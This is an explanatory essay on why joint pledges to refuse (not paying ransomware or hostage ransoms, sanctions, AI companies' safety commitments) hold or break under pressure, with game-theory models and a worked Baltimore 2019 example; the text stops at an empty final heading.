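# When joint pledges to refuse hold under pressure: ransoms, sanctions and AI restraint

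## What a joint refusal pledge is and how it can fail

A joint refusal pledge is a public promise by several parties that none of them will do a named thing, even when they would benefit from doing it. Governments have promised together not to pay ransoms, coalitions of states refuse to trade with an aggressor, and AI companies have promised not to release powerful systems untested. The harm from keeping such a promise tends to come later and fall on one member. In the Counter Ransomware Initiative's *CRI joint statement on ransomware payments* (2023), 46 countries and Interpol agreed that institutions under their national governments should not pay criminals who lock up their computers. Signing required no immediate sacrifice, but a government that later loses its tax records or hospital systems to an attack may suffer serious harm by keeping the promise, while the other signatories are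 unaffected.

Terrorism researchers found the same difficulty with a single government's pledge. Under a no-concessions policy, a government declares that it will not pay or otherwise reward hostage-takers. This looks sensible until someone is taken hostage. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, point out that a government may regret the policy if the hostage is important enough, because holding out may then be worse for it than giving in. They call the policy "time inconsistent", meaning that the best plan beforehand is no longer the best choice when the government has to carry it out.

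On that day, a member faces acute pressure, meaning a sudden, large loss that falls on one member and that giving in would reduce. The strength of the pressure depends on the net cost of refusing, which is what the member loses by refusing minus what it would lose by giving in. Suppose a city must spend $1.5 million to rebuild its network if it refuses a ransom. If it paid, it would lose $500,000, counting the ransom, the remaining repairs and any penalty or disgrace for breaking its word. Its net cost of refusing is $1 million.

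### How the costs and benefits fall

Refusing helps people other than the one who refuses. *["Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks]* is an awkward title for a simple observation.

In that paper's model, several firms face attackers over many periods, and each firm that pays encourages further attacks on itself and everyone else. In KU News' *Corporate victims of ransomware may make matters worse by paying attackers*, co-author Debabrata Dey compared a firm that pays to a paper factory that pollutes a river, harming the fishermen downstream.

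When a city refuses to pay, the whole group benefits but that city alone bears the cost. Suppose 1,000 cities have pledged not to pay, and one city's refusal discourages gangs enough to save each of them $2,000 in expected losses. The group gains $2 million, but the city that refused gets only $2,000 of this and bears the whole net cost of $1 million. The pledge therefore depends on a member that, at that moment, loses heavily by keeping it.

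The other cities could fix this with a side payment, which is money, supplies or other help given to a member to offset what it loses by refusing. About $1,000 from each would be enough, and each would still be better off. The 2023 ransomware statement does not set up a fund for such payments.

A pledge can also lose its benefit through substitution, when someone else supplies what the members refuse to supply. An embargoed state may find another seller, and a kidnapper may get the ransom from the hostage's employer if a government refuses to pay.

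### Pledges, laws, treaties and policies

Unlike a pledge, a law applies to people whether or not they promised anything, and it usually carries a penalty. The G7 Information Centre's *Extract from Communiqué* (2013) contains both a pledge and a reference to a legal duty. The leaders of the G8, a group of large economies, made the pledge themselves by declaring that they "unequivocally reject" ransoms to terrorists. They also cited a United Nations Security Council resolution that requires states to prevent such payments to designated groups.

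States choose to join a treaty, as they do a pledge, but a treaty creates obligations under international law and often sets procedures for disputes and withdrawal. The ransomware statement does neither. Its members wrote that their institutions "should not" pay, added in a footnote that this was subject to domestic law, and named no penalty.

Unlike a member of a joint pledge, a government with its own no-concessions policy can drop it without letting down anyone who made the same promise in return. Members of a joint pledge can go further and make conditional commitments, which bind a member only while named others also refuse. Sanctions fit more than one of these categories, because governments agree jointly to refuse trade and then usually make the refusal law for their own firms.

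### Four outcomes

A member under acute pressure may keep the pledge. After a ransom deadline passed and militants in the Philippines killed a Canadian hostage, Canada, a G8 member, said that it "does not and will not" pay, according to National Observer's *Canada 'does not and will not' pay ransom to terrorists, Trudeau says* (2016).

A member breaches a pledge by doing what it promised to refuse while the pledge still applies, and it can do so in secret. Four months after the G8 declaration, four French hostages came home from the Sahara. According to DW's *Hostages homecoming* (2013), Le Monde reported a ransom of €20 million and French ministers denied paying any. If Le Monde was right and the money came from the state, France secretly breached the pledge.

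Florence, Alabama, illustrates what an open breach might look like. Its mayor told KrebsOnSecurity (2020) that the city would pay about $291,000 to a ransomware gang. *Despite resolution not to give in to hackers' ransom demands* (Cluley, 2020) contrasts that decision with a 2019 resolution of the United States Conference of Mayors. It is unclear whether the resolution covered Florence, so the city may not have breached a pledge.

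The last possibility is an open release, meaning a declared exemption, waiver, rewording or withdrawal that frees a member from the pledge. The law firm Pillsbury reads the 2023 ransomware statement as leaving room for emergency exceptions. A government that publicly invoked such an exception and then paid a ransom would have used an open release.

A member released from the pledge by a declared exception may pay the same money to the same criminals as a member who breaches it in secret. But the other members know about a declared exception and can plan for it. Because using an exception isn't a breach, a pledge with generous enough exceptions can go unbroken and still prevent very little.

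### Why survival is hard to measure

A pledge that nobody has tested looks just like one that held under pressure. Political scientists who study military alliances have struggled with this problem for decades. Alliances are promises to help rather than to refuse, but they too require little of an ally in peacetime and a great deal when war comes.

Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, found that allies did what their treaties required 74.5% of the time. Earlier counts had suggested that allies joined a partner's war only about 25% of the time, but much of this apparent unreliability came from including wars that the treaties did not require allies to join. Many treaties covered only particular enemies or regions, and many did not oblige anyone to fight.

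In a newer count covering two centuries, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) find that members honoured about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war. Reliability is lower after the Second World War, particularly for alliances with many members, but that result comes mainly from a small number of closely related cases.

Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, objects that studies of this kind test only alliances that faced a war between states, and so leave out those that prevented war by deterring the attacker. Storm also notes that the usual coding gives no credit for military help short of joining the war. One count using such methods found that the United States had fulfilled none of its alliance commitments since 1945, although most of its alliances endured. A tally of ransomware incidents will likewise make a pledge not to pay look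 weaker than it was, because a gang that passes over a government it expects not to pay leaves no incident to count.

Secrecy causes the opposite error. The payer wants to avoid blame, and intermediaries may have their own reasons for silence. In the French case, a relative of another hostage said the foreign ministry had told her that the government would not pay but an employer might, according to The Irish Times' *France denies paying ransom as hostages return*. So even proof that money changed hands would not show who had paid or whether that payer had promised anything.

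With AI companies, the missing evidence is often about ordinary conduct. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from promises the companies had made to the US government. A company scored zero on an indicator when the search didn't find sufficient public documentation, so a zero could mean that the company had broken its promise or that it had kept it and published nothing. The commitments had no monitoring mechanism, and so no verification, which is how parties check whether the others are keeping an agreement.

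Members also choose which promises to make. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) describe a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds that orchestras with few rehearsals make no more mistakes than orchestras with many, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may be playing easier music. States, too, may keep their treaties because they sign ones that require little of them. Downs and colleagues therefore look at an agreement's "depth", which is how much it changes states' behaviour compared with having no agreement.

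Researchers dispute how strong this effect is. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) examined an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule under which states promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. From 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. But among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% before they signed, in a decline that began about four years earlier. After von Stein corrected statistically for unmeasured traits that lead states both to sign and to comply, the commitment itself seemed to do little to constrain them.

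Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members, and they challenged the statistical method. The IMF case is also extreme, because the Fund encouraged states to remove their restrictions before they signed. Still, the warning applies to refusal pledges, because a government that expects no attack, or a company with no model near the stated threshold, can join without giving anything up and be counted as a faithful member.

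### What would count as a fair test

A fair test needs a member known to be bound, a known pressure and an observable choice.

It can be hard to tell whom a pledge binds and how firmly. Pillsbury notes that in the United States the 2023 ransomware pledge covers only the federal government, so a payment by a state, a city or a company would not breach it. Officials may also describe a pledge as stronger than it is. In CSIS's *A Discussion of the 2023 Counter Ransomware Initiative with DNSA Anne Neuberger*, Neuberger, a US deputy national security adviser, presented the 2023 pledge as a commitment that member governments "will not" pay, but the signatories had written "should not".

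The scope of the AI commitments also depends on their wording. The July 2023 version covered models more powerful than the current industry frontier. Wang and colleagues report that the version for companies that joined that September covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Only the September wording would cover a model that beat its developer's previous best but still trailed the industry leaders.

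Pressure is easiest to establish when someone makes a demand with a price and a deadline. The Florence gang asked for 39 bitcoin and settled for 30. Competition puts more diffuse pressure on companies, and a company that relaxes a promise after a rival's launch may have had other reasons. The choice must also be visible. Florence's council voted unanimously to pay, according to the Associated Press' *Alabama city to pay $300,000 ransom in computer system hack* (2020). In the French case, outsiders have only an allegation and a denial.

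A case that meets all these conditions shows what one member did under pressure. Judging whether the pledge affected that decision also requires knowing what a similar party without a pledge would have done. Canada, for example, might have refused to pay in 2016 because of its own policy, even without the G8 declaration.

### Five bodies of evidence

Ransomware is malicious software that blocks access to a computer system until the victim pays. Many gangs also copy the victim's files and threaten to publish them, so even victims with good backups face pressure to pay. National governments and American mayors have made pledges against paying. HSToday's *Mayors Vow to Not Pay Ransomware Attackers* reproduces text from the mayors' resolution.

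Refusing to pay a kidnapper's ransom puts the hostage's life at risk. Governments have declared no-concessions policies for decades, alone and together, so researchers have a longer record to study, though much of it concerns payments that the supposed payers deny.

Sanctions are joint refusals to trade with, lend to or otherwise deal with a target state. A lead country organises the coalition and does most of the enforcement, and it often has to hold together members that depend on the target to very different degrees. Exemptions and waivers often appear in published legal texts, so these open releases from the pledge are easier to trace than a secret ransom.

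AI companies' safety commitments come mainly from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their promises include testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Pressure to break these promises may come from a faster competitor or from a government that wants a safeguard removed.

Limits on chips and compute would be agreements between states. Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models, and a developer needs a great deal of it to build a frontier system. Inspectors could in principle count chips and data centres because they are physical, so much of the work on such agreements is about verification, or how one government could confirm that another was staying within a limit without learning the other's commercial or military secrets.

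## Why a member under pressure gives in

A member of a joint refusal pledge who comes under acute pressure has to compare two losses. If it counts only its own gains and losses, and can put a figure on each, it will refuse when

D − G − A ≤ pF + sB

D is the member's loss if it refuses. G is its loss if it gives in, including the ransom and any remaining repairs but not the penalty for breaking the pledge, which is a separate term. D − G is how much more the member loses by refusing than by giving in, before any penalty. A is the help that others give a member for refusing. On the right-hand side, p is the chance that others discover a breach, and F is the penalty that follows. B is the whole group's future benefit from this one refusal, and s is the member's share of B.

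### Baltimore in 2019

On 7 May 2019 ransomware disabled part of Baltimore's computer network. HSToday reported that the ransom note asked for 3 bitcoin per system or 13 bitcoin, then worth about $76,280, for all of them. The price would rise after four days, and the city had ten days to get its files back. By 21 May the 13 bitcoin were worth around $100,000, according to WGBH's *Ransomware cyberattacks on Baltimore put city services offline* (2019), which is why dollar figures for the demand differ. Avi Rubin, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told the station that the attack was like thieves driving off with a truck full of the paperwork for every pending permit and house sale, then demanding money to return it.

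Baltimore refused to pay the ransom, and later estimated that the attack cost about $18.2 million. This included $10 million for the clean-up and $8 million in lost or delayed revenue, according to ITPro's *Recovery costs for Baltimore hack to exceed $18m*.

Nobody knows how much Baltimore would have saved by paying, or how much its refusal was worth to other cities, so the example below uses assumed values for both.

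| Term | Baltimore example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| D, loss if it refuses | $18 million | City's estimate, rounded |
| G, loss if it gives in | $9.08 million | The ransom, plus half the recovery cost (assumption) |
| A, help from others | $0 | Assumption |
| pF, expected penalty | $0 | Assumption |
| B, benefit to all cities | $100 million | Assumption |
| s, Baltimore's share | 1/1,400 | Assumption: 1,400 cities benefit equally |

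The net cost of refusing is $18 million minus $9.08 million, or about $8.9 million. Baltimore's own share of the benefit is $100 million divided by 1,400, or about $71,000. Refusing costs the city roughly 125 times what it gets back, although the cities together gain far more than Baltimore loses.

The assumption that paying would have saved half the recovery cost matters less than one might expect. Paying would have been cheaper for Baltimore if it saved more than about $148,000, less than 1% of the bill. The benefit to all cities would have to be about $12.5 billion for a 1,400th share of it to cover the net cost of $8.9 million.

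### Why Baltimore refused anyway

Baltimore had made no promise to other cities when it refused to pay the ransom. Its mayor, Bernard "Jack" Young, introduced the mayors' resolution against paying ransoms only after the attack. So the city refused despite having even less reason to than a member of a pledge would have had.

One reason was distrust. Sheryl Goldstein, the mayor's deputy chief of staff for operations, said that victims who pay have "less than a 50-50 chance" of recovering their data, according to SecureWorld (2019). She added that the city would have to search its systems for intruders even if it paid, and so would bear much of the cost either way. Suppose she was right, and paying had a 40% chance of working and would have saved a tenth of the $18 million if it worked. Paying would then save $720,000 on average for a ransom of $76,000, which is much less attractive than in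 the first example but still a good bet.

Young also worried that the attackers might leave other malicious software behind and extort the city again. If paying raised the expected cost of future attacks on Baltimore by about $570,000, refusing would become cheaper even without a pledge or a penalty.

The evidence on whether criminals keep their side of the bargain was mixed. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez Castro and Cartwright, 2019) said that they often do, and that the gang behind the CryptoWall program had built a good reputation for returning files, but it described this evidence as anecdotal. New America's *The Case for Paying the Ransom* argued that even a doubtful chance was worth taking, since the city would have risked only $80,000 against a bill of $18 million.

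The same think tank also published *(Almost) Never Pay the Ransom*, which argues against paying partly because of reputation. If a mayor even says publicly that he is considering payment, criminals may conclude that the city is worth attacking again. Any benefit from a reputation for refusing goes to the city that earns it, so Baltimore's share of the total benefit may have been much larger than one part in 1,400. How much larger depends on whether gangs choose victims by their past behaviour or attack any network they can get into.

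Young also objected on principle. "We won't reward criminal behavior," he wrote. The inequality has no term for that objection. He could cite FBI and Secret Service advice too, though SecureWorld describes a school district in Roseburg, Oregon, that paid against the FBI's advice.

Finally, Young may not have known how expensive refusing would be. He had already said no by 21 May, and the $18 million estimate seems to have come later. A week after that first refusal, he still said that he was not considering payment and that Baltimore would encourage other cities not to pay, according to *Baltimore says it will not pay ransom after cyberattack* (2019).

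### The attacker chooses the price

The attacker decides how much to demand, but the inequality treats the cost of giving in as fixed. In the mid-1970s the economist Reinhard Selten modelled this choice as a game between a kidnapper and the hostage's family. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) describes the steps of the game. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage and, if he does, names a demand. The family offers all, part or none of it. The kidnapper then releases or kills the hostage, and the police may catch him in either case.

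By the time the family makes its offer, killing the hostage would gain the kidnapper nothing and could bring a heavier punishment. A family that knew it was dealing with a coldly rational kidnapper could therefore offer nothing and expect the hostage back. Selten made the threat believable by allowing for a kidnapper who acts against his own interest when the offer falls short. If the demand is R and the offer is C, the chance of such a killing is

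a(1 − C/R)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. Paying in full removes the danger, and offering nothing raises it to a.

The family's best response depends on the size of the demand. It pays a small one in full, offers only part of a larger one, and offers nothing if the demand is very large. The kidnapper does best by asking for the most that the family will still pay in full, which is

R = aW / [(1 + a)(1 − q)]

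Here W is the family's loss if the hostage dies and q is the chance that the police catch the kidnapper. A higher q raises the ransom because, in the model, the family gets its money back if the police catch him and so is willing to pay more. If a is one half and the police have no chance of catching him, the kidnapper asks for a third of W.

In the first Baltimore example, a working key would have saved the city $9 million. A third of that is $3 million, about 40 times what the gang asked for. The gang may not have known what the files were worth, or it may have wanted quick and certain payment. Either way, a family in Selten's game would have paid such a small demand at once. But as Cartwright and colleagues point out, the game leaves out the possibility that the criminal takes the money and keeps the files, which was one of Young's worries.

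If a group that has pledged not to pay makes refusing a little easier for its members, or paying a little more expensive, the attacker can lower the ransom until paying is attractive again.

### Promises made before anyone is taken

The family in Selten's game makes no promise in advance. *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) examines when a government would want to commit beforehand to never negotiating. In its game, the government first decides how much to spend on security, which affects how often attempts to seize hostages fail. The terrorists then attack if they expect to gain, given their chances of capturing someone and of winning concessions. The government does not know in advance how much it will lose by refusing, because that depends on who is captured. This uncertainty causes the time inconsistency described earlier.

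Sandler and Arce list the conditions under which such a promise would end hostage-taking. The terrorists would have to believe it, and the government would have to know beforehand what it might lose by keeping the promise. Security would have to be good enough to defeat every attempt. The terrorists would also have to want only concessions, but some groups gain from publicity or martyrdom even when the government refuses. Sandler and Arce doubt that any of these conditions holds in practice. They note that the Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and that Israel, which also had a policy of not negotiating, was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren seized at Maalot in 1974.

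A promise to refuse can deter kidnappers even if the government sometimes breaks it. Suppose kidnappers gain 100 from a concession and lose 20 from a failed attempt. They gain on average only if the government gives in more than one time in six. If they picked hostages at random, a government that held firm nine times out of ten would deter them. But they can look for the hostages a government would find hardest to abandon. If the government gives in half the time for those hostages, taking them is profitable even if it always refuses in other cases.

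Lapan and Sandler also studied a multi-period version of the game, in which a government has a reputation to protect. Giving in then harms the government beyond the concession itself, because it gives later hostage-takers reason to expect another. Sandler and Arce write that ruling out concessions altogether would require taking the choice away from the government, for example through a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment.

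### Members who profit from the others' refusal

When several governments face the same enemy, each can leave the hard work to the others. Sandler and Arce give an example in which two countries each decide whether to attack a terrorist group. Each attack gives both countries 4 and takes 6 from the attacker. If both attack, each gains 2. If only one attacks, it loses 2 and the other gains 4. Each does better by staying out whatever the other does, so neither attacks.

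In 1988 the economist Dwight Lee added another option, in which a country lets terrorists operate from its territory as long as they attack elsewhere. Lee found that each country would prefer this deal both to retaliating and to doing nothing. *On the optimal retaliation against terrorists* (Lee and Sandler, 1989) calls a country that makes such a deal a "paid rider". While a free rider only benefits from the safety that other countries' efforts produce, a paid rider also reduces that safety by giving terrorists a haven in return for not being attacked. This leaves the other countries with less reason to keep fighting.

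The examples in that paper rest largely on accusations. The Reagan administration accused Greece of tacitly agreeing to treat Arab terrorists leniently if they did not operate there. Others accused France of similar arrangements with Palestinian and Basque groups. If those arrangements existed, they did not protect France for long. In 1986 a group demanding the release of three prisoners carried out a series of bombings there.

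The same temptation can arise in an embargo. When most countries refuse to sell to a state, that state will pay more to any remaining seller, so the other members' loyalty increases the reward for breaking the embargo. G may even become negative, meaning the member who gives in makes a profit. By contrast, a ransomware victim still loses money if it pays, and the other victims' refusal does not earn it anything.

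Lee and Sandler also thought that elected officials would give too little weight to delayed benefits. In April 1986 the United States bombed Libya in retaliation for an attack on a Berlin discotheque. Over the next two weeks, at least 42 terrorist incidents, threats or hoaxes targeted American or British interests, about five times the usual number. But Europe, which had 218 international terrorist incidents in the year before the raid, had only 156 in 1986 and 150 the year after. Lee and Sandler credit the raid with reducing terrorism in the long run, though annual totals cannot separate its effect from other causes. An official who expected to leave office soon would have been affected more by the initial rise in incidents than by the later fall.

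### How the future restrains members

Members who expect to cooperate for many years have something to lose by breaking a promise today. Suppose that cooperation is worth 10 a year to each member, and that each member values a benefit one year away at 80% of the same benefit now. The discount factor is then 0.8. Next year's cooperation is worth 8 today, the following year's 6.4, and so on, and the whole series adds up to

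10 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 40

If a breach would end cooperation for good, a member will resist a temptation worth 30 but not one worth 60.

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984; journal version 1986) used this reasoning to explain why firms that quietly keep prices high find it hardest to do so when business is good. With the numbers above, suppose four firms each earn 10 in a normal year. A firm that cuts its price slightly can take all the customers and earn almost 40, a gain of about 30. That is less than the 40 or so it would lose once cooperation ended, so it keeps its price high. In a rare boom that doubles everyone's profits, the gain from cheating rises to about 60. The future loss is still about 40, because one boom does not make later years any better, so the firm now earns more by cheating.

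In the model, the firms anticipate this and lower their prices during the boom. When each earns about 13.3 instead of 20, a firm gains no more than 40 by cheating, so they can keep cooperating. If they could choose only between the full monopoly price and open competition, they would compete whenever demand was high. Rotemberg and Saloner found some support for the model in the railways of the 1880s and the car industry of the 1950s, where price wars broke out in periods of high demand.

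Cooperation is also harder to sustain with more firms. With two, a firm gains only 20 by cheating in the boom, and full cooperation survives, but with six, a firm gains 50 by cheating even in a normal year, and full cooperation is impossible. Selten's *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many* has a similar dividing line, between four and six firms, in a different model.

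A refusal pledge is harder to protect than a cartel for several reasons. A boom affects all the firms in a cartel and they can all see it, whereas acute pressure falls on one member of a pledge, and the others may not know how severe it is. Firms can lower a price by a few per cent, but a city either pays the gang or does not. The threat to punish a member who gives in is also less believable. Once trust has gone, firms go back to competing because it is more profitable, but 1,399 cities are unlikely to start paying ransoms because one of them did.

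### Escape clauses

If a pledge cannot hold in the worst cases, its members could agree in advance on how to handle them. An escape clause lets a member temporarily suspend its obligations without breaking or leaving the agreement, so using one is a form of open release. Most trade agreements have one. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main world trade agreement before 1995, a country that used the clause to protect an industry had to negotiate compensation with the exporters it harmed or accept equivalent barriers in return.

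*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that cannot predict how strongly their own industries will demand protection. They first bargain over the cost of using an escape clause, then set their trade barriers in each period. A government under unusual pressure can pay the cost, protect its industry for one period and return to cooperating. Its partner accepts this because it may need to do the same one day.

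The loss a member takes by using the clause has to fall within a certain range. Suppose the member that values future cooperation at 40 loses 35 by using the clause. It will not use the clause for a temptation of 30. For a temptation of 60 it will, because it keeps 25 of the 60 and its 40 of future cooperation. That total of 65 is better than the 60 it would get by breaking the agreement. If the loss were 45, the total would be only 55, and the member would break the agreement instead. If the loss were 5, the member would use the clause for every minor difficulty, and the agreement would achieve little.

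Rosendorff and Milner conclude that agreements last longer and are easier to reach when they include escape clauses with a suitable penalty for using them. Governments bargain hard over terms they expect to live with for decades, and the chance of temporary relief makes the original terms matter less.

The main objection is that members will abuse the clause. Rosendorff and Milner accept that escape clauses can weaken an agreement's credibility. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study governments that know how much political pressure they face but whose partners do not. Such a government could falsely claim an emergency. Requiring governments to give something up when they use the clause discourages false claims even when nobody can check them, but governments can look for a less demanding alternative. A country that accuses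 foreign firms of selling at unfairly low prices can raise barriers without providing the compensation that the escape clause requires, and some trade economists call this "a poor man's" escape clause.

Extortion makes the problem worse. An escape clause in a treaty does not cause a steel industry to decline, but an exception for hospitals would give a ransomware gang a reason to attack them, because the gang can read the pledge and choose its victims accordingly. Charging hospitals to use the exception might limit false claims, but it would not stop the gang from creating real emergencies.

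### What would change the decision

In the first Baltimore example, refusing leaves the city about $8.85 million worse off than paying, after counting its share of the common benefit. Changing any term in the inequality can close that gap.

The most direct way to keep a member from giving in is to make refusing cheaper. If paying still saved half the recovery cost, refusing would have been the better choice for Baltimore only if the total bill had been below about $295,000. Cartwright and colleagues note that a victim with a recent backup loses almost nothing when criminals lock its files, but the researchers saw little sign that organisations were taking such precautions.

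Other members could also help pay. About $6,300 from each of the other 1,399 cities would have covered the gap, and each would have received a $71,000 benefit. Insurance makes refusing cheaper if it covers recovery, but it makes giving in cheaper if it reimburses the ransom. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision*, which draws on interviews with 65 professionals, identifies ways insurance can push victims toward either choice.

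The penalty needed to deter a city from paying depends heavily on how likely other cities are to discover the payment. If the chance were 90%, a penalty of $9.8 million would be enough. If it were 10%, the penalty would have to be almost $89 million, which no group of cities could realistically impose.

An attacker may also respond to the penalty. *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks* finds that taxes or subsidies can discourage payment if attackers do not adapt. Attackers who do adapt may make victims more likely to pay, and then a ban may be the only remedy. How far attackers can adapt depends on how much of the victim's loss is the ransom. Even if Baltimore's attackers had cut their demand to zero, they would have offset only $76,000 of a multimillion-dollar penalty.

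The last possibility is a pledge with fewer and larger members, each receiving a larger share of the benefit. If the benefit stayed at $100 million, Baltimore would have refused in its own interest as one of 11 equal members, but not as one of 12. A pledge by 11 ordinary cities would deter far fewer attacks than one by 1,400, so to keep the benefit that large, the members would have to be the victims that attackers most want. Sandler and Arce describe such a case in another version of their example. Attacking the terrorists still costs 6, but the United States, as the terrorists' favourite target, gains 8 from its own attack instead of 4. It therefore benefits from attacking even if Europe does nothing.

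## Whom the ransomware pledges bind, and who paid afterwards

In one sentence of their 2023 statement, the members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative agreed that "relevant institutions" under their national governments should not pay ransoms. They did not define "relevant", and they made the promise subject to domestic law. They also "strongly discourage anyone" from paying, which is broader but weaker.

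That wording clearly covers a national tax office but not a private company. Whether it covers cities, provinces and hospitals depends on how each country organises its public services. In the United States, Pillsbury reads the promise as covering only the federal government, which leaves out most schools and police departments. The promise does not cover a private hospital, but it might cover one run by a national health service.

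The United Kingdom, which led the work on the statement with Singapore, has described the promise differently. In *UK and Singapore lead international action to support ransomware victims* (2024), the UK government wrote that "no central government funds" should go towards ransoms. Suppose a gang locks the computers of a state-owned railway, and the railway pays out of ticket sales. That would go against the original wording if the railway is under the government's authority, but not against the British description. If a ministry instead gave a private hospital the money for a ransom, that would go against the British description but not the original wording.

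The published text does not include the emergency exceptions that Pillsbury reads into the statement, such as when an attack on a hospital endangers patients. If a government used one to justify paying a ransom, the other members could fairly say they had never agreed to it.

The number of signatories is uncertain. The British copy lists 46 countries and Interpol. Canada's copy, published for the Counter Ransomware Initiative (2023), lists only 43 countries, omitting India, Rwanda and Ukraine, although Neuberger named India among the governments that had committed. Cybersecurity Dive reported that all 50 members (48 countries, the European Union and Interpol) endorsed the statement.

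### What later summits added and dropped

At the same 2023 summit, the Counter Ransomware Initiative (2023) announced an online forum where members could ask one another for help, and a shared blacklist of the digital wallets that criminals use. A year later the Counter Ransomware Initiative (2024) reported that the United States had launched a fund to help members quickly after an attack and to improve their defences. Cybersecurity Dive (2024) reported that the money would come from members and private companies.

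This fund is the closest thing to a side payment in the initiative's record. However, the announcement did not include an amount, and members did not make the help conditional on refusing to pay a ransom.

The 68 members at the 2024 summit did not repeat the promise not to pay. Instead, 39 countries joined insurance bodies in endorsing guidance for victims. The guidance encourages organisations to report attacks, check their backups and consider their options before paying, so an organisation can follow it and still pay.

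The Counter Ransomware Initiative's *Our Shared Vision and Commitment* (2025) again left out the promise. The initiative had 74 members by then, and 67 of them endorsed new guidance on protecting supply chains. Members also wrote in the statement that "we are failing to deter or degrade ransomware actors".

The initiative, which had grown to 76 countries and organisations, held its 2026 summit behind closed doors in Singapore on 16 October. Pundyk, Kim and Pérez-Alonso (2026) report in *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?* that it published neither a joint statement nor a summary from its steering committee.

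Members did not withdraw the promise in 2024 or 2025, so it presumably still binds the original signatories. Eighteen countries and organisations joined in 2024 and six more in 2025, but members did not specify in either year's statement whether joining meant accepting the earlier promise. Denmark and Finland, for example, may never have made it. On 3 December 2026, Britain announced a legal ban on ransom payments by hospitals, councils and schools, among others (Zorz, 2026, *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*).

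It would be hard to find out whether a signatory had paid. The 2023 statement does not require governments to report attacks or payments to one another. Between the 2024 and 2025 summits, five member countries used the initiative's portal to seek help against ransomware attacks. Members did not publish the countries' names or how the attacks ended. A government that paid through a contractor would have good reason to hide it, so a lack of known payments would not show that members had kept the pledge.

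### What the mayors agreed to

The United States Conference of Mayors adopted its resolution in Honolulu in the summer of 2019. The text that HSToday reproduced gives six reasons, followed by a single decision that the conference "stands united against paying ransoms in the event of an IT security breach". It includes no penalty for cities that pay, no fund for those that refuse, no emergency exception and no duty to report an attack.

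The mayors issued the resolution as a conference and did not state that any particular city would refuse to pay. News reports still called it a vow or a pledge. Reporters at Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, noted that it was not a binding policy and that no federal law stopped local governments from paying.

Smart Cities Dive reported that more than 225 mayors agreed to the U.S. Conference of Mayors' resolution, but Medill's reporters put the number at more than 1,400. The larger figure probably includes every mayor the conference represents, since Kovacs, in *U.S. Mayors Pledge Not to Give in to Ransomware Demands*, writes that the conference represents over 1,400 mayors of cities with at least 30,000 people. According to the conference's *Criminal and Social Justice Standing Committee* page, only mayors who attend the annual meeting vote, with one vote for each city,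 though the positions they adopt "collectively represent the views of the nation's mayors". If 225 mayors voted, about five in six of those represented took no part in the decision.

The mayors sought money for cities from the federal government rather than from one another. In a separate resolution, they supported the State Cyber Resiliency Act, a bill that would have given state and local governments grants to prepare for attacks. Such grants could make refusing cheaper in future, but they would not pay the recovery costs of a city that had just refused.

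### Cities that paid and cities that refused

American cities were already divided over paying ransoms before the resolution. Atlanta refused a demand for about $51,000 in March 2018, and more than a third of its software applications went partly or fully offline. Medill reports that the mayor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, put the cost at $7.2 million, while Kovacs writes of tens of millions. West Haven, Connecticut, paid $2,000. Two Florida cities, Riviera Beach and Lake City, took advice from outside counsel and paid about $600,000 and $460,000 weeks before the mayors met.

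Atlanta and Baltimore, both large cities, refused fairly small demands, while the two Florida cities are much smaller and paid far more. Four cases are too few to prove much, but a large city can probably survive a long recovery more easily. Lake City, with about 12,000 people, was much smaller than the cities the conference represents, so the mayors' resolution may have left out many of the places that would find it hardest to refuse.

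Florence, Alabama, which paid about $291,000 in 2020, is a more useful case because it was attacked after the resolution. With about 40,000 people, it was large enough for its mayor to join the conference. But the payment was a breach only if the mayor was a member, if the resolution bound members who had not voted for it, and if standing "united against" ransoms amounts to a promise. A membership list could settle the first point. The other two depend on what the mayors meant, which the resolution's text doesn't settle.

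Attackers showed no sign of being discouraged. In August 2019, a month or two after the mayors met, ransomware hit 22 government targets in Texas, and evidence suggested that a single attacker was responsible. Sherban Naum of the security firm Bromium told Medill that attackers would not give up just because a victim announced it would refuse to pay. He expected that an attack on something like a power grid could leave a city no real choice but to pay.

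More recent evidence suggests that local governments still often pay. *The State of Ransomware 2026*, a report by the security company Sophos, draws on a survey of 2,158 organisations in 17 countries that had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. According to Sophos' summary, 72% of local and state government organisations paid, more than in any other sector. Some of these were outside the United States, and many would have had nothing to do with the mayors' conference, so the figure doesn't show how often the pledge was broken. The sample may also include few local governments. Still, 72% would be surprisingly high if refusing had become normal for local governments since 2019.

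### How many victims pay

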